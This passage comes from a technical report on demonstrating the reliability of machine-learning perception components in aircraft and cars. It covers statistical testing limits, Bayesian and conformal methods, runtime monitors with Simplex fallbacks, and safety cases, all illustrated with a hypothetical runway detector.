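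A detector also has to be much better than required to be likely to pass. One with a true rate of one error in 100,000 landings, ten times better than required, has a 74% chance of completing 30,000 landings without an error. It has a 92% chance of passing the longer test that permits one error, so the extra landings reduce the manufacturer's risk of failing with a good detector.

### Why successive pictures are not separate trials

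Each landing involves 600 pictures, so a developer might hope to collect 30,000 trials from 50 landings. But successive pictures tend to share their errors. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent trials that m related ones are worth:

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between errors in two pictures from the same landing. If ρ is 0.5, the 600 pictures are worth two independent ones. Even if ρ is only 0.01, they are worth 86.

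Landings can be related too. If the detector completes 30,000 landings without an error, but all at the same 50 airfields, the test contains only 50 trials of how it copes with a new airfield. By the same rule, it could always fail at 3/50, or about 6%, of all airfields, even if the engineers chose the 50 at random.

A further difficulty is that an average failure rate can hide a higher rate in rare conditions. If landings into a low sun make up 1% of all landings, engineers would need 3 million landings in ordinary flying to get the 30,000 required to show a failure rate of one in 10,000 in that condition. *CUBICS* (2026) describes a statistical model with a separate failure probability for each situation. Such a model shows where more evidence is needed, but engineers still have to collect that evidence.

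### The limits of life testing

Testing against the strictest targets would take impractically long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a single copy would run for more than a million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

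Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day in service and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so testing them this way saves no time. Replaying recorded landings to the runway detector is also fast, but it doesn't help much, because a frozen network gives the same answers to the same pictures every time. Each new trial needs a new landing. In a replay, the detector's errors also don't change the aircraft's path or the pictures that follow, as they would in a real landing.

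Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from probability theory. An observer who starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing should give it this chance of running for another t hours:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure is one half. Testers would have to observe a billion failure-free hours before they could expect another billion with the same probability.

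Finding and fixing faults does not solve this problem. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, the total testing time up to the 40th failure was 22 times the program's mean time to failure at that point. By the 130th failure it was 70 times, because the frequent faults appear first and the later ones are rare. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the repaired program needs another long test run to establish confidence in it. This is especially difficult for a learned component, since retraining changes nearly every parameter. If the runway detector fails on landing 29,000 and its developers retrain it, the earlier landings provide little evidence about the new detector unless the developers can show that it is no worse than the old one.

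Redundancy helps less than multiplying the parts' failure rates would suggest. Butler and Finelli point out that claims of very low failure rates for redundant systems depend on the assumption that the parts fail independently, which experiments cannot confirm at such rates. According to Littlewood and Strigini, even separately developed programs tend to fail together because some inputs are harder than others. In the hypothetical aircraft, the monitor must miss no more than one in 1,000 of the detector's errors. Showing this takes about 3,000 detector errors, all caught by the monitor. A detector that errs once in 10,000 landings would need 30 million landings to produce them, as many as a test without a monitor would need. The engineers therefore have to create errors artificially and argue that the monitor would treat real ones the same way.

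Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the zero-failure rule to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the equivalent claim about injuries would need only a few million miles without one. Companies can now compare crash statistics from driverless fleets with those for human drivers, but the driverless data come from cars already in service.

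According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its top safety level, yet notes that showing extremely high reliability this way is very difficult. Many people have since cited a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, as the most that testing can show. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny having claimed any such limit and say that what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can afford. Testing the runway detector on 30,000 landings, for example, is expensive but possible.

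### Counting what engineers already know

The zero-failure rule leaves out what the engineers knew before the test. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge in a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate, and updates the prior with the test results. When a test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that two common choices, the uniform and Jeffreys priors, can make the result dangerously optimistic because they contain unjustified assumptions. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that the Jeffreys prior for failure rates, though meant to be neutral, gives more weight to rates near zero than a flat prior does.

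Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some ambitious goal ε. It then uses the least favourable prior that fits this belief. If the test produces no failures, that prior puts the probability c on the goal ε and the rest just above the limit p, which gives

confidence that the rate is at most p = c·(1 − ε)ⁿ / [c·(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − c)·(1 − p)ⁿ]

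Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to the driving example. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor with only 10% prior confidence needs 476 million, well above Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

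For the runway detector, let the goal be one error in a million landings, 100 times better than the target. The formula then requires these numbers of landings without an error:

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Landings needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 50% | 29,700 |
| 10% | 52,000 |

The method saves testing only if the assessor is already more than 50% confident that the detector is far better than required. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple, conventional safety subsystem that engineers can verify. It is much harder to justify for a learned detector alone. No number of good landings can support a failure rate below the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

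A failure during the test greatly increases the amount of testing needed. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, if one death occurs, supporting a limit of about 4 deaths per billion miles takes 3.9 billion miles with 90% prior confidence, compared with 1.2 billion under a uniform prior. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that even such calculations can be too optimistic if the log leaves out details. The paper considers a safety monitor whose log records that it was wrong but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. In one example, recovering the confidence lost after a single failure takes about 1,000 times as many good decisions once the assessor accounts for the type of failure, and with weaker prior knowledge, no number of good decisions is enough.

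All these figures also assume independent trials. Salako and Muhammad found that if the assessor has some doubt about this, worst-case confidence first rises and then falls towards zero as failure-free trials accumulate. This happens because a very long run of successes starts to look like a long spell of easy conditions. A detector tested through one clear, dry summer could produce such a run.

Prior evidence can also come from another place or an earlier version of the software. Zhao and colleagues imagine a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and then moves to another. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous for the car, the old miles count in full. With 99% confidence, the car needs another 19 million miles, and with 80% it needs 170 million, more than the first city required. The same calculation applies to retrained software. *Reusing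 Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) uses this approach to apply evidence from winter driving to summer driving on the same roads. To claim 99% confidence that a retrained runway detector is no less safe than the earlier version, its developers would need evidence about a network they cannot interpret.

### Searching for rare failures

Importance sampling makes testing more efficient by choosing dangerous conditions more often than they occur in service and then correcting for the choice. Each failure in the test counts with the weight

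(how often the condition occurs in service) / (how often it occurs in the test)

For example, a detector might be wrong in one of 200 landings into a low sun and one of 100,000 other landings, with 1% of all landings into a low sun. If engineers make half the test landings into a low sun, each error there counts as 0.02 and each error elsewhere as 1.98. The estimate of the overall error rate is then as precise as one from about three times as many landings in ordinary flying.

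Importance sampling can also increase the number of test landings needed. If 90% of the test landings were into a low sun, each error in other conditions would count almost ten times, so one error more or less would change the estimate substantially. The engineers would then need about 1.6 times as many landings as with ordinary flying. They therefore need a good idea of which conditions cause failures, as well as the correct frequency of every condition. If some failures occur only in conditions that the test never includes, weighting the results cannot account for them.

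Researchers have used this method mainly in simulation. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) reported that it evaluated a simulated driving system 2 to 20 times faster than random sampling. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reported a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times from training the surrounding cars to create dangerous situations. These speed-ups reduce the number of trials but do not make the simulated traffic more realistic.

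Another approach, multilevel splitting, reaches a rare failure in stages. The engineers first simulate ordinary landings and keep the tenth that drift furthest from the centreline. They start new simulations from those, keep the worst tenth again, and repeat. Six stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million, which takes about 6,000 simulations in total at 1,000 per stage. The method works if the aircraft drifts into danger gradually, but not if a detector works perfectly until it suddenly mistakes a taxiway for the runway, because no earlier drift shows which simulations are closer to failure.

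Engineers who only want to find failures can drop the weights and use falsification, in which an algorithm measures how close each simulated run came to breaking a requirement and adjusts the inputs to bring the next run closer. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025), in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied falsification to eight systems, including adaptive cruise control and a rocket landing, each with both a conventional and a learned controller. They warn that established verification methods are often inadequate for learned controllers.

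Engineers can also search for weaknesses in the data. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, added test pictures chosen to expose defects, such as pictures with added noise or with combinations of conditions that the original test sets lacked. Measured performance fell for both a stop-sign recogniser and a network that finds railway tracks, which showed that the original test sets had hidden weaknesses. Deliberately difficult cases like these do not give an estimate of the failure rate.

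### What simulation can replace

A simulator could run 30 million landings in a reasonable time, and car companies already run simulations on that scale. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2020 that Waymo had driven more than 10 billion simulated miles, compared with 20 million on real roads. With so many trials, chance is no longer the main source of doubt. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that the remaining doubt is mostly about the test equipment and the program that decides whether each answer was right.

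Simulated tests of a camera-based detector also depend on how closely the simulated images match real ones. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, warn that differences between a simulator and the real world can lead engineers to underestimate the risk severely. Suppose the runway detector fails on a kind of reflection that the simulator cannot produce and that occurs once in 50,000 real landings. The detector could complete 30 million simulated landings without an error and still fail in real landings 200 times as often as the target allows. Engineers would need 30 million real landings to show by test flights alone that all the failures the simulator omits together occur less than once in 10 million landings, so simulation has not removed the original problem. Simulation is far more useful for failures whose physical causes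 engineers understand and can check against real flights.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a limit on the detector's error instead of a failure rate for a limit chosen in advance. The 99% guarantee from 999 landings, with one error recorded for each, follows from ranking the errors. The next landing's error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order, and 990 of those places are within the limit. The argument needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

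The guarantee does need exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the landings is equally likely. This is slightly weaker than independence, but it excludes any trend or change. If the engineers recorded the 999 landings in summer and the next one is in winter, the landings are not exchangeable and the guarantee no longer holds. The example uses one error per landing because treating successive pictures as separate examples would cause the same problem as before.

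The 99% is also an average over all the sets of 999 landings that the engineers might have recorded. With an unlucky set, the limit will be too low. This matters most for strict targets. If the engineers record 9,999 landings and use the largest error as their limit, the next landing has at least a 99.99% chance of staying within it. Yet there is a 37% chance that the limit they chose will be exceeded more often than once in 10,000 landings. To reduce that chance to 5%, they need about 30,000 landings, the same number as under the zero-failure rule.

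The guarantee also does not hold separately for each condition, so all the landings that exceed the limit could be into a low sun. The limit may also be too large to be useful, for example if it is 6 metres and the autopilot needs the error to stay below 1 metre.

### Probabilistic guarantees and audits

He and colleagues propose proving that the average risk over all scenarios is below a stated threshold, instead of proving that every scenario is safe. Their example thresholds are 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft and 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects. They would represent the environment as a probability distribution and use statistical methods to bound the risk. They suggest assuming that other people or machines reacting to the system will behave as badly as laws and expert knowledge make plausible. This aim is more realistic than certainty, but the proposal is still a research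 plan, and any proof would depend on how well the distribution matches the world.

Bensalem and colleagues also argue for statistical guarantees, after concluding that existing methods do not deliver provable ones. Their plan is to test the complete system in a realistic simulation, analyze the learned component separately, and then extend the component's guarantee to the whole system. This resembles the division of the landing requirement between the detector and the rest of the aircraft. The difficult step is again finding how likely each input is in service.

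Auditors already use a more modest version. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the method of TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company that has developed its audit catalogue since 2019. The applicant needs a precise statistical definition of the domain where the model will work, and minimum performance requirements that depend on the risk. The model must then pass a statistical test on examples drawn independently from that domain. Auditors have found problems such as test data that leaked into training, poorly defined domains, neglected biases and missing checks for changes in the data over time.

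For the runway detector, an auditor could list the airfields and operating hours in the domain, draw a random sample weighted by expected traffic, and have the aircraft fly those approaches. Random selection prevents the developer from choosing easy airfields, and new flights cannot be in the training data. The sample size still limits what the auditor can conclude. After 300 approaches with no errors, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the detector is wrong in fewer than one landing in 100, but its share of the safety requirement is 100 times stricter.

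## Limiting the component while it runs

Even if tests show that a detector is wrong only once in 10,000 landings, nobody can predict which landing that will be. With runtime assurance, a monitor checks the learned component during operation and switches control to a simpler, trusted function when the system gets close to a safety limit. The safety argument then depends less on the component and more on the monitor and the trusted function, which engineers can try to verify by conventional methods.

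### The Simplex architecture

The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers safely test new controllers on safety-critical systems. The architecture combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them.

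In the hypothetical aircraft, the runway detector and the autopilot together form the high-performance controller. The safe controller, or fallback, applies full power and climbs straight ahead, which it can do without a picture of the runway. The autopilot proposes a command once a second. The monitor calculates where the aircraft could be by the next check if it followed that command, and whether the fallback could still recover from there. If it could, the command goes ahead; otherwise, the fallback takes over.

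The monitor has to act before the aircraft is in danger, because the fallback needs time and height to work. Suppose that wrong guidance makes the aircraft sink at v metres per second. It may sink for one second before the next check and for two more while the engine and controls respond. If the fallback then accelerates the aircraft upwards at 2 metres per second squared, the total height lost is

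3v + v²/4

The fallback needs about 21 metres of height if the aircraft is descending at 5 metres per second, and about 11 metres at 3 metres per second. On a normal 3-degree approach, the aircraft is down to 21 metres when it is 400 metres from the touchdown point, so from there on the monitor can allow only descents slower than 5 metres per second.

The fallback's recoverable region is the set of states from which it can recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that a good switching rule depends on how well engineers can describe this region. If they underestimate it, the monitor will interrupt good landings, and if they overestimate it, the monitor will switch too late. Calculating in flight which states the aircraft can reach describes the region more precisely but takes more computing power.

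Engineers also need a rule for handing control back. If the monitor used the same limit for switching to the fallback and for switching back, small fluctuations near it could make the two controllers alternate rapidly. In the hypothetical landing, the fallback could keep control until the aircraft has climbed to a safe height.

### Physical limits and barrier functions

Monitoring is easiest when the limit is a physical quantity that trusted sensors can measure, such as speed, height or the distance to the edge of permitted airspace. A control barrier function turns such a limit into a rule that applies at every moment. If h is the distance to the limit, the rule is

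dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a constant that the engineers choose. With α set to 0.5 per second, an aircraft 4 metres from the limit may approach it at up to 2 metres per second, and an aircraft 1 metre away at only 0.5. An aircraft that obeys the rule never crosses the limit. But real aircraft cannot change speed instantly, so engineers have to choose h and α so that the aircraft can always obey.

A barrier function also lets the monitor correct a command instead of replacing the controller. The monitor picks the permitted command closest to the one the controller proposed. In *A ROS Package for UAV Run Time Assurance with In-the-Loop Reachability*, Llanes and Coogan combined barrier functions with calculations of the states a drone can reach. Their software keeps a drone from hitting obstacles while an unverified controller flies it.

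Researchers have tested runtime assurance in flight. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), a team including the US Air Force Research Laboratory used drones to demonstrate neural-network controllers for inspecting spacecraft. Ancel et al. (2024) describe NASA flight tests of drones for use over cities, in which the safety functions ran independently of the unassured autopilot and could start an emergency response automatically or through the pilot. These flights show that the architecture can run on real aircraft, but they produce far too few errors to measure how often a monitor misses one.

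A barrier function also needs an accurate position to work correctly. If the hypothetical monitor took the aircraft's sideways position from the runway detector, a wrong output from the detector would make the monitor keep the aircraft over the wrong strip of ground.

### The aviation standard

Aviation has a standard for this kind of design, ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It offers runtime assurance as an alternative for functions too complex for design-time assurance. It also covers off-the-shelf functions not developed to aerospace standards. The 2017 edition covered unmanned aircraft, while the 2021 title refers to aircraft systems in general.

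ASTM still requires the trusted parts to meet the assurance level set by the safety assessment. It also sets requirements for finding the safe boundaries and for how much the runtime assurance covers. For the hypothetical aircraft, where undetected wrong guidance could be catastrophic, both the monitor and the fallback would probably have to meet a demanding level.

According to Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, the standard's developers also wanted the FAA to let manufacturers with a compliant monitor keep changing the complex function without recertifying the aircraft. This would be very useful for a learned component, because its developers expect to retrain it. But it is safe only if the monitor catches practically every dangerous error. The hypothetical monitor misses one in 1,000, so if retraining made the detector produce ten times as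 many dangerous errors, ten times as many would get past the monitor.

### Comparing independent sensors

The hypothetical monitor raises an alarm when the detector and the second source of position disagree by more than a threshold. Suppose that when both work properly, their disagreement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and that the monitor has to catch detector errors of 5 metres. With a threshold of 3 metres, it gives a false alarm in 0.3% of comparisons and misses 2.3% of the errors. Lowering the threshold to 1.9 metres reduces the misses to 0.1% but raises false alarms to 5.6%.

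A better second sensor removes most of this conflict. If the standard deviation were half a metre, a threshold of about 3.5 metres would meet the same requirement with almost no false alarms.

Cofer's design for a taxiing aircraft used three such monitors. A neural network estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline from camera images, and the monitors made their own estimates from satellite navigation, conventional image processing and inertial sensors. The system used whichever monitor had the most reliable estimate. The monitors were diverse but not fully independent. The image-processing monitor could reset the satellite one, and either could supply the inertial monitor's starting position, so an error in one estimate could spread to another.

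### When one cause disables both

The hypothetical detector's target assumes that it and the monitor fail independently. Suppose instead that in 1% of the detector's errors, whatever misled the detector also blinds the monitor. If the second source of position is another camera, a low sun could do this. A satellite receiver would not mind the sun, but it might share a power supply or an attitude sensor with the detector. The share of errors that the monitor misses becomes

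0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011

or 1.1% instead of 0.1%. The detector is wrong in one of 10,000 landings, so undetected wrong guidance now occurs about 1.1 times in a million landings. The target is once in 10 million, and the system exceeds it elevenfold.

Improving the monitor in other ways hardly helps, because even if it caught every error without a shared cause, the system would still fail at ten times its target rate. The engineers could instead require a detector that is wrong in only one of 110,000 landings, but demonstrating that would take about 330,000 landings without an error instead of 30,000. Removing the shared cause takes less effort if they can find it. Testing is a poor way to find it, because ruling out a shared cause behind 1% of detector errors would take about 300 naturally occurring errors, or 3 million landings.

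The nuclear industry has long dealt with this problem. *GURU* (2026) reports that the main common-cause concern for digital control systems in nuclear plants is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is design diversity, in which the copies use different designs. For the hypothetical aircraft, this favours a monitor with a different kind of sensor over a second neural network processing the same image.

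### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Other monitors look for signs that the network is unreliable on the current input. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three such monitors on a real runway-detection task. One checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the operational design domain. Another compared each picture's brightness, colour saturation, visual complexity and number of edges with those of the training pictures. The third examined values inside the network and rejected a picture if they fell outside the ranges seen when the network was right.

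The team trained a small detector on 6,410 synthetic pictures of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 other runways. By the team's strict standard for marking the runway's position, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the test pictures.

| Monitor | Share of wrong pictures caught | False alarms, as a share of all pictures | Errors among the accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
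| Operating conditions | 23% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Picture statistics | 20% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 20% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but the component was hardly more reliable on the pictures they accepted than it had been without them. The first two did little better than chance. The operating-conditions monitor rejected about 20% of all pictures, and rejecting 20% at random would have caught about 20% of the errors. Dario and colleagues chose simple methods to illustrate their classification, and better methods may get better results. They conclude that the monitors reject too many good pictures for use in safety-critical systems. None of the monitors came close to catching 99.9% of errors, as the hypothetical monitor has to.

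The same study shows a common cause impairing both the detector and a monitor. When the researchers added heavy noise to the pictures, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of them. The monitor inside the network caught fewer than 6% of these errors, compared with 20% of the errors on ordinary pictures, probably because the noise also disturbed the values it relied on. The picture-statistics monitor caught all of the errors, but only by rejecting every noisy picture. Under a moderate blur like frosted glass, the picture-statistics monitor caught only about 16% of the errors.

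Results on simpler tasks look better. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), a monitor recorded which neurons were active on training pictures of traffic signs and raised an alarm at unfamiliar patterns. On test data similar to the training data, it raised alarms on 4.58% of pictures. The network was wrong on 54.54% of those pictures, so almost half of the alarms were false. These figures do not show how many errors the monitor missed.

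*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) connected a monitor to a fallback in a flight simulator. A network used camera pictures to keep a taxiing aircraft within 6 metres of the centreline, and its perception began to degrade between 13 and 19 seconds into the run. The monitor was a second network, trained to compress and rebuild pictures taken on clear mornings. It rebuilt unfamiliar pictures badly, and a large enough error made the aircraft brake to a stop. With the tolerated risk set as low as 5%, there were almost no false alarms, and over 80% of the cases would have ended in failure without the intervention. These results are much better than those for runway detection, but the simulated weather differed greatly from the training pictures, and subtle changes are harder to detect. A 5% risk is also much higher than the one missed error in 1,000 that the hypothetical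 monitor is allowed.

The National Academies recommend that every learned component have its own detector of unfamiliar inputs, but they call collecting data for such a detector paradoxical. Once developers have examples of unfamiliar inputs, they will usually want to train the component on them, which makes them familiar. Better tests cannot remove this problem. Developers can keep some examples back to measure the detector's error rate, but the measurement is valid only if those examples are representative of the unfamiliar inputs the component will meet later.

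The National Academies found that this assumption "cannot be checked prior to deployment". A detector of unfamiliar inputs learns only the kinds of variation in its training data. If no training picture for the hypothetical aircraft showed a solar farm beside a runway, the network might represent the glare the same way as an ordinary wet surface, and the monitor would not flag the image as unusual. The same gap in the data could therefore cause both the wrong guidance and the missing alarm.

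### Why perception is harder to guard than control

A monitor needs a definition of safe behaviour that it can check in operation. Goodloe gives the example of a learned autopilot that must stay inside a geofence, a boundary on a map. A simple program can compare the aircraft's position with the boundary. No such program can check whether a classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat, because it would have to solve the same recognition problem again. Cofer asked whether engineers can build a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the learned component. They often can when the task is steering within known limits, but usually not when it is recognising what is in a picture.

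A partial solution is to check the component's outputs against what the whole system needs. In *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath (2024) replace the perception network with a simple worst-case or probabilistic model. They then calculate the conditions the network's outputs must meet for the aircraft to stay safe, and use a monitor to check those conditions. In the hypothetical landing, such a monitor might reject a position that jumps 20 metres between pictures, but it would accept a wrong position that changes smoothly.

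Detecting obstacles offers a better check in some conditions, because a solid object reflects laser light whatever it is. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier system in which a conventional lidar program watches for obstacles that a car's neural network has missed. The program is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies

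y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. With invented values of 0.01 for k and 0.2 metres for b, the guarantee covers objects 0.7 metres high at 50 metres, but objects 0.4 metres high only at 20 metres. If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared after half a second's delay, it can drive at up to 78 km/h and still stop for the taller object, but at only 46 km/h for the shorter one.

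Bansal and colleagues tested the idea in a driving simulator by making the network ignore a parked obstacle. The network alone hit the obstacle in all ten runs. With the lidar program, the car never hit it, but every run ended in a full stop. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, where it posed no danger, the earlier system still stopped so often that it finished only one run in ten. The new version also uses the lane markings the network detects to judge whether an obstacle is in the way, and it finished seven in ten.

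The guarantee assumes that obstacles stand still and the sensors work, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps into the road. Because the system uses lane markings, the paper's calculations also allow for a higher risk than in the earlier system if lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Bansal and colleagues treat the two as independent because neither uses the other's output. In their experiment, though, a single network produced both from the same camera and lidar data, so one disturbance could affect both. This kind of lidar check would not help the hypothetical runway detector, because a runway is flat.

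Perception also makes it harder to choose a safe response. A car can often stop, although not safely in the fast lane of a motorway. An aircraft that stops on a runway may be in the path of the next one to land. Cofer's taxiing system therefore had an intermediate command to slow down, which shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. At half the speed, an aircraft needs about a quarter of the distance to brake. The National Academies similarly recommend that a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer until it can.

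An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and each climb away from the runway has its own risk. Suppose that one climb in a million ends in a catastrophe. If false alarms interrupted one good landing in ten, the resulting climbs would cause a catastrophe once in 10 million landings, the same rate that the target allows for undetected wrong guidance. A persistent cause, such as mist, could also trigger the alarm on every attempt, forcing the aircraft to land elsewhere. False alarms are therefore a safety problem, and engineers cannot make a poor monitor safe just by making it more sensitive.

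### Keeping foundation models in an assisting role

Zheng and colleagues' advice not to make a foundation model the trusted core of a vehicle is part of their proposed Foundation Model Assurance Stack, which applies the Simplex idea to such models. The model must express its interpretation of a scene in an explicit form that conventional programs can check, such as a list of objects with their positions, relations and uncertainties. Before deployment, engineers gather evidence from the system's architecture, testing and verification. A monitor, a verified safe controller and a switching mechanism then use this evidence in operation.

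Suppose the hypothetical aircraft's engine fails and a foundation model suggests a field for an emergency landing. The interface could require the field's coordinates, its estimated length, the model's uncertainty and when the estimate expires. A conventional program could check on a map that the field is long enough and within gliding distance, but it could not check whether people were standing there. If the answer were out of date or too uncertain, the program would choose a field from an approved list instead.

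The architecture determines what the monitor can observe, verification supplies the limits that must hold, and testing sets thresholds such as the amount of uncertainty to tolerate. Zheng and colleagues stress that a threshold found by testing is not a formal guarantee. A shield can reject or change a single action that would break a limit, and the safe controller takes over if the assumptions behind the model's use no longer hold. Zheng and colleagues also point out that a monitor cannot check every verified property, because some depend on future events or on physical states that no sensor measures.

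The case for limiting a model's authority to what something else can check is sound and follows the same reasoning as Simplex. Nobody has yet answered whether the complete stack would make a vehicle safe enough. Zheng and colleagues present a research agenda and support it with examples of individual parts. NeuroSymLand turns a drone's view of the ground into a scene description with probabilities, and a separate step reasons about safety before the drone lands. RusTReach combines a learned navigation policy with calculations of where the vehicle could go next. These examples make the parts plausible but do not show how often the combined system would fail.

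Two of the problems that Zheng and colleagues leave open would matter most for such a figure. Nobody has a general method for combining a proof about one part of the vehicle with a test result for another into a single claim about the whole vehicle. Perception errors also carry over into the scene description, so a monitor that uses the description would be working from the same errors as the planner.

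## Building the assurance case and getting approval

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a defined use. Engineers use it to combine proofs, test results, data checks and expert judgement into one conclusion that an assessor can examine. When the conclusion concerns safety, they usually call the argument a safety case.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector is wrong in at most one of 10,000 landings". Evidence is a record that establishes facts, such as a test log. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. DO-178C leaves that reasoning implicit, so Holloway and Graydon had to reconstruct it. In a safety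 case the developers write it out, so an assessor can object to a particular step.

Writing an assurance case by hand is slow. *I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) mentions a preliminary safety case for airport surface surveillance that already ran to 200 pages. Engineers therefore reuse patterns, which are arguments with blanks for the details of a particular system.

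### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York with a safety case pattern for each stage of developing a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a network that finds stop signs for a self-driving car.

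In Stage 1, engineers set the scope by deciding what the component must do for the vehicle to be safe, whatever technology they later choose. They derive three requirements from the car's speed, its braking and the number of stop signs it will meet. The component must detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

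In stage 2 they turn these into requirements that developers can measure on a model. The example uses a single metric, mean average precision. The model must score at least 0.90, and must also do so in rain, fog, glare and poor light, and with damaged or partly hidden signs.

Stage 3 covers the data, and the pattern separates the claim that the data requirements are sufficient for a safe model from the claim that the data meet those requirements. In stage 4, the developers train candidate models and log every choice and the reason for it. In stage 5, an independent team tests the chosen model and adds proofs where it can.

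Stage 6 covers the component as installed, including monitoring in service. In the example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the weights less precisely, so the team repeats the verification on that computer. A problem at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

### A short case for the runway detector

For the hypothetical runway detector, the main claim would be that it gives wrong guidance in at most one of 10,000 landings within its operational design domain. A much shortened case might look like this:

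| Stage | Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | One error in 10,000 landings is low enough for the aircraft | Hazard assessment and description of the architecture | The monitor fails independently and misses at most 1 error in 1,000 |
| 2. Requirements | Guidance stays within limits if the runway's corners are within five pixels | Geometric calculations and simulated landings | The filter removes errors shorter than one second |
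| 3. Data | The data cover the domain and have accurate labels | Coverage counts and a relabelled sample | The list of factors omits nothing important |
| 4. Training | The detector relies on the runway and not on its surroundings | Pictures with altered surroundings, and retraining without chosen airfields | The developers thought of the likely shortcuts |
| 5. Verification | The error rate is at most one in 10,000 | 30,000 landings at 50 airfields without an error | The 50 airfields represent the rest |
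| 6. Deployment | The installed detector behaves like the tested one | Repeated tests on the aircraft's computer | Maintenance keeps the camera aligned |

The remaining doubt is that none of the 50 airfields has a large solar farm beside the runway. By the zero-failure rule, up to 3/50, or about 6%, of all airfields could still have one. Suppose glare from the panels reached the detector's camera in a tenth of the landings at those airfields and always made it give wrong guidance. If landings were spread evenly over all airfields, up to 0.6% of all landings would have wrong guidance, 60 times the detector's allowance.

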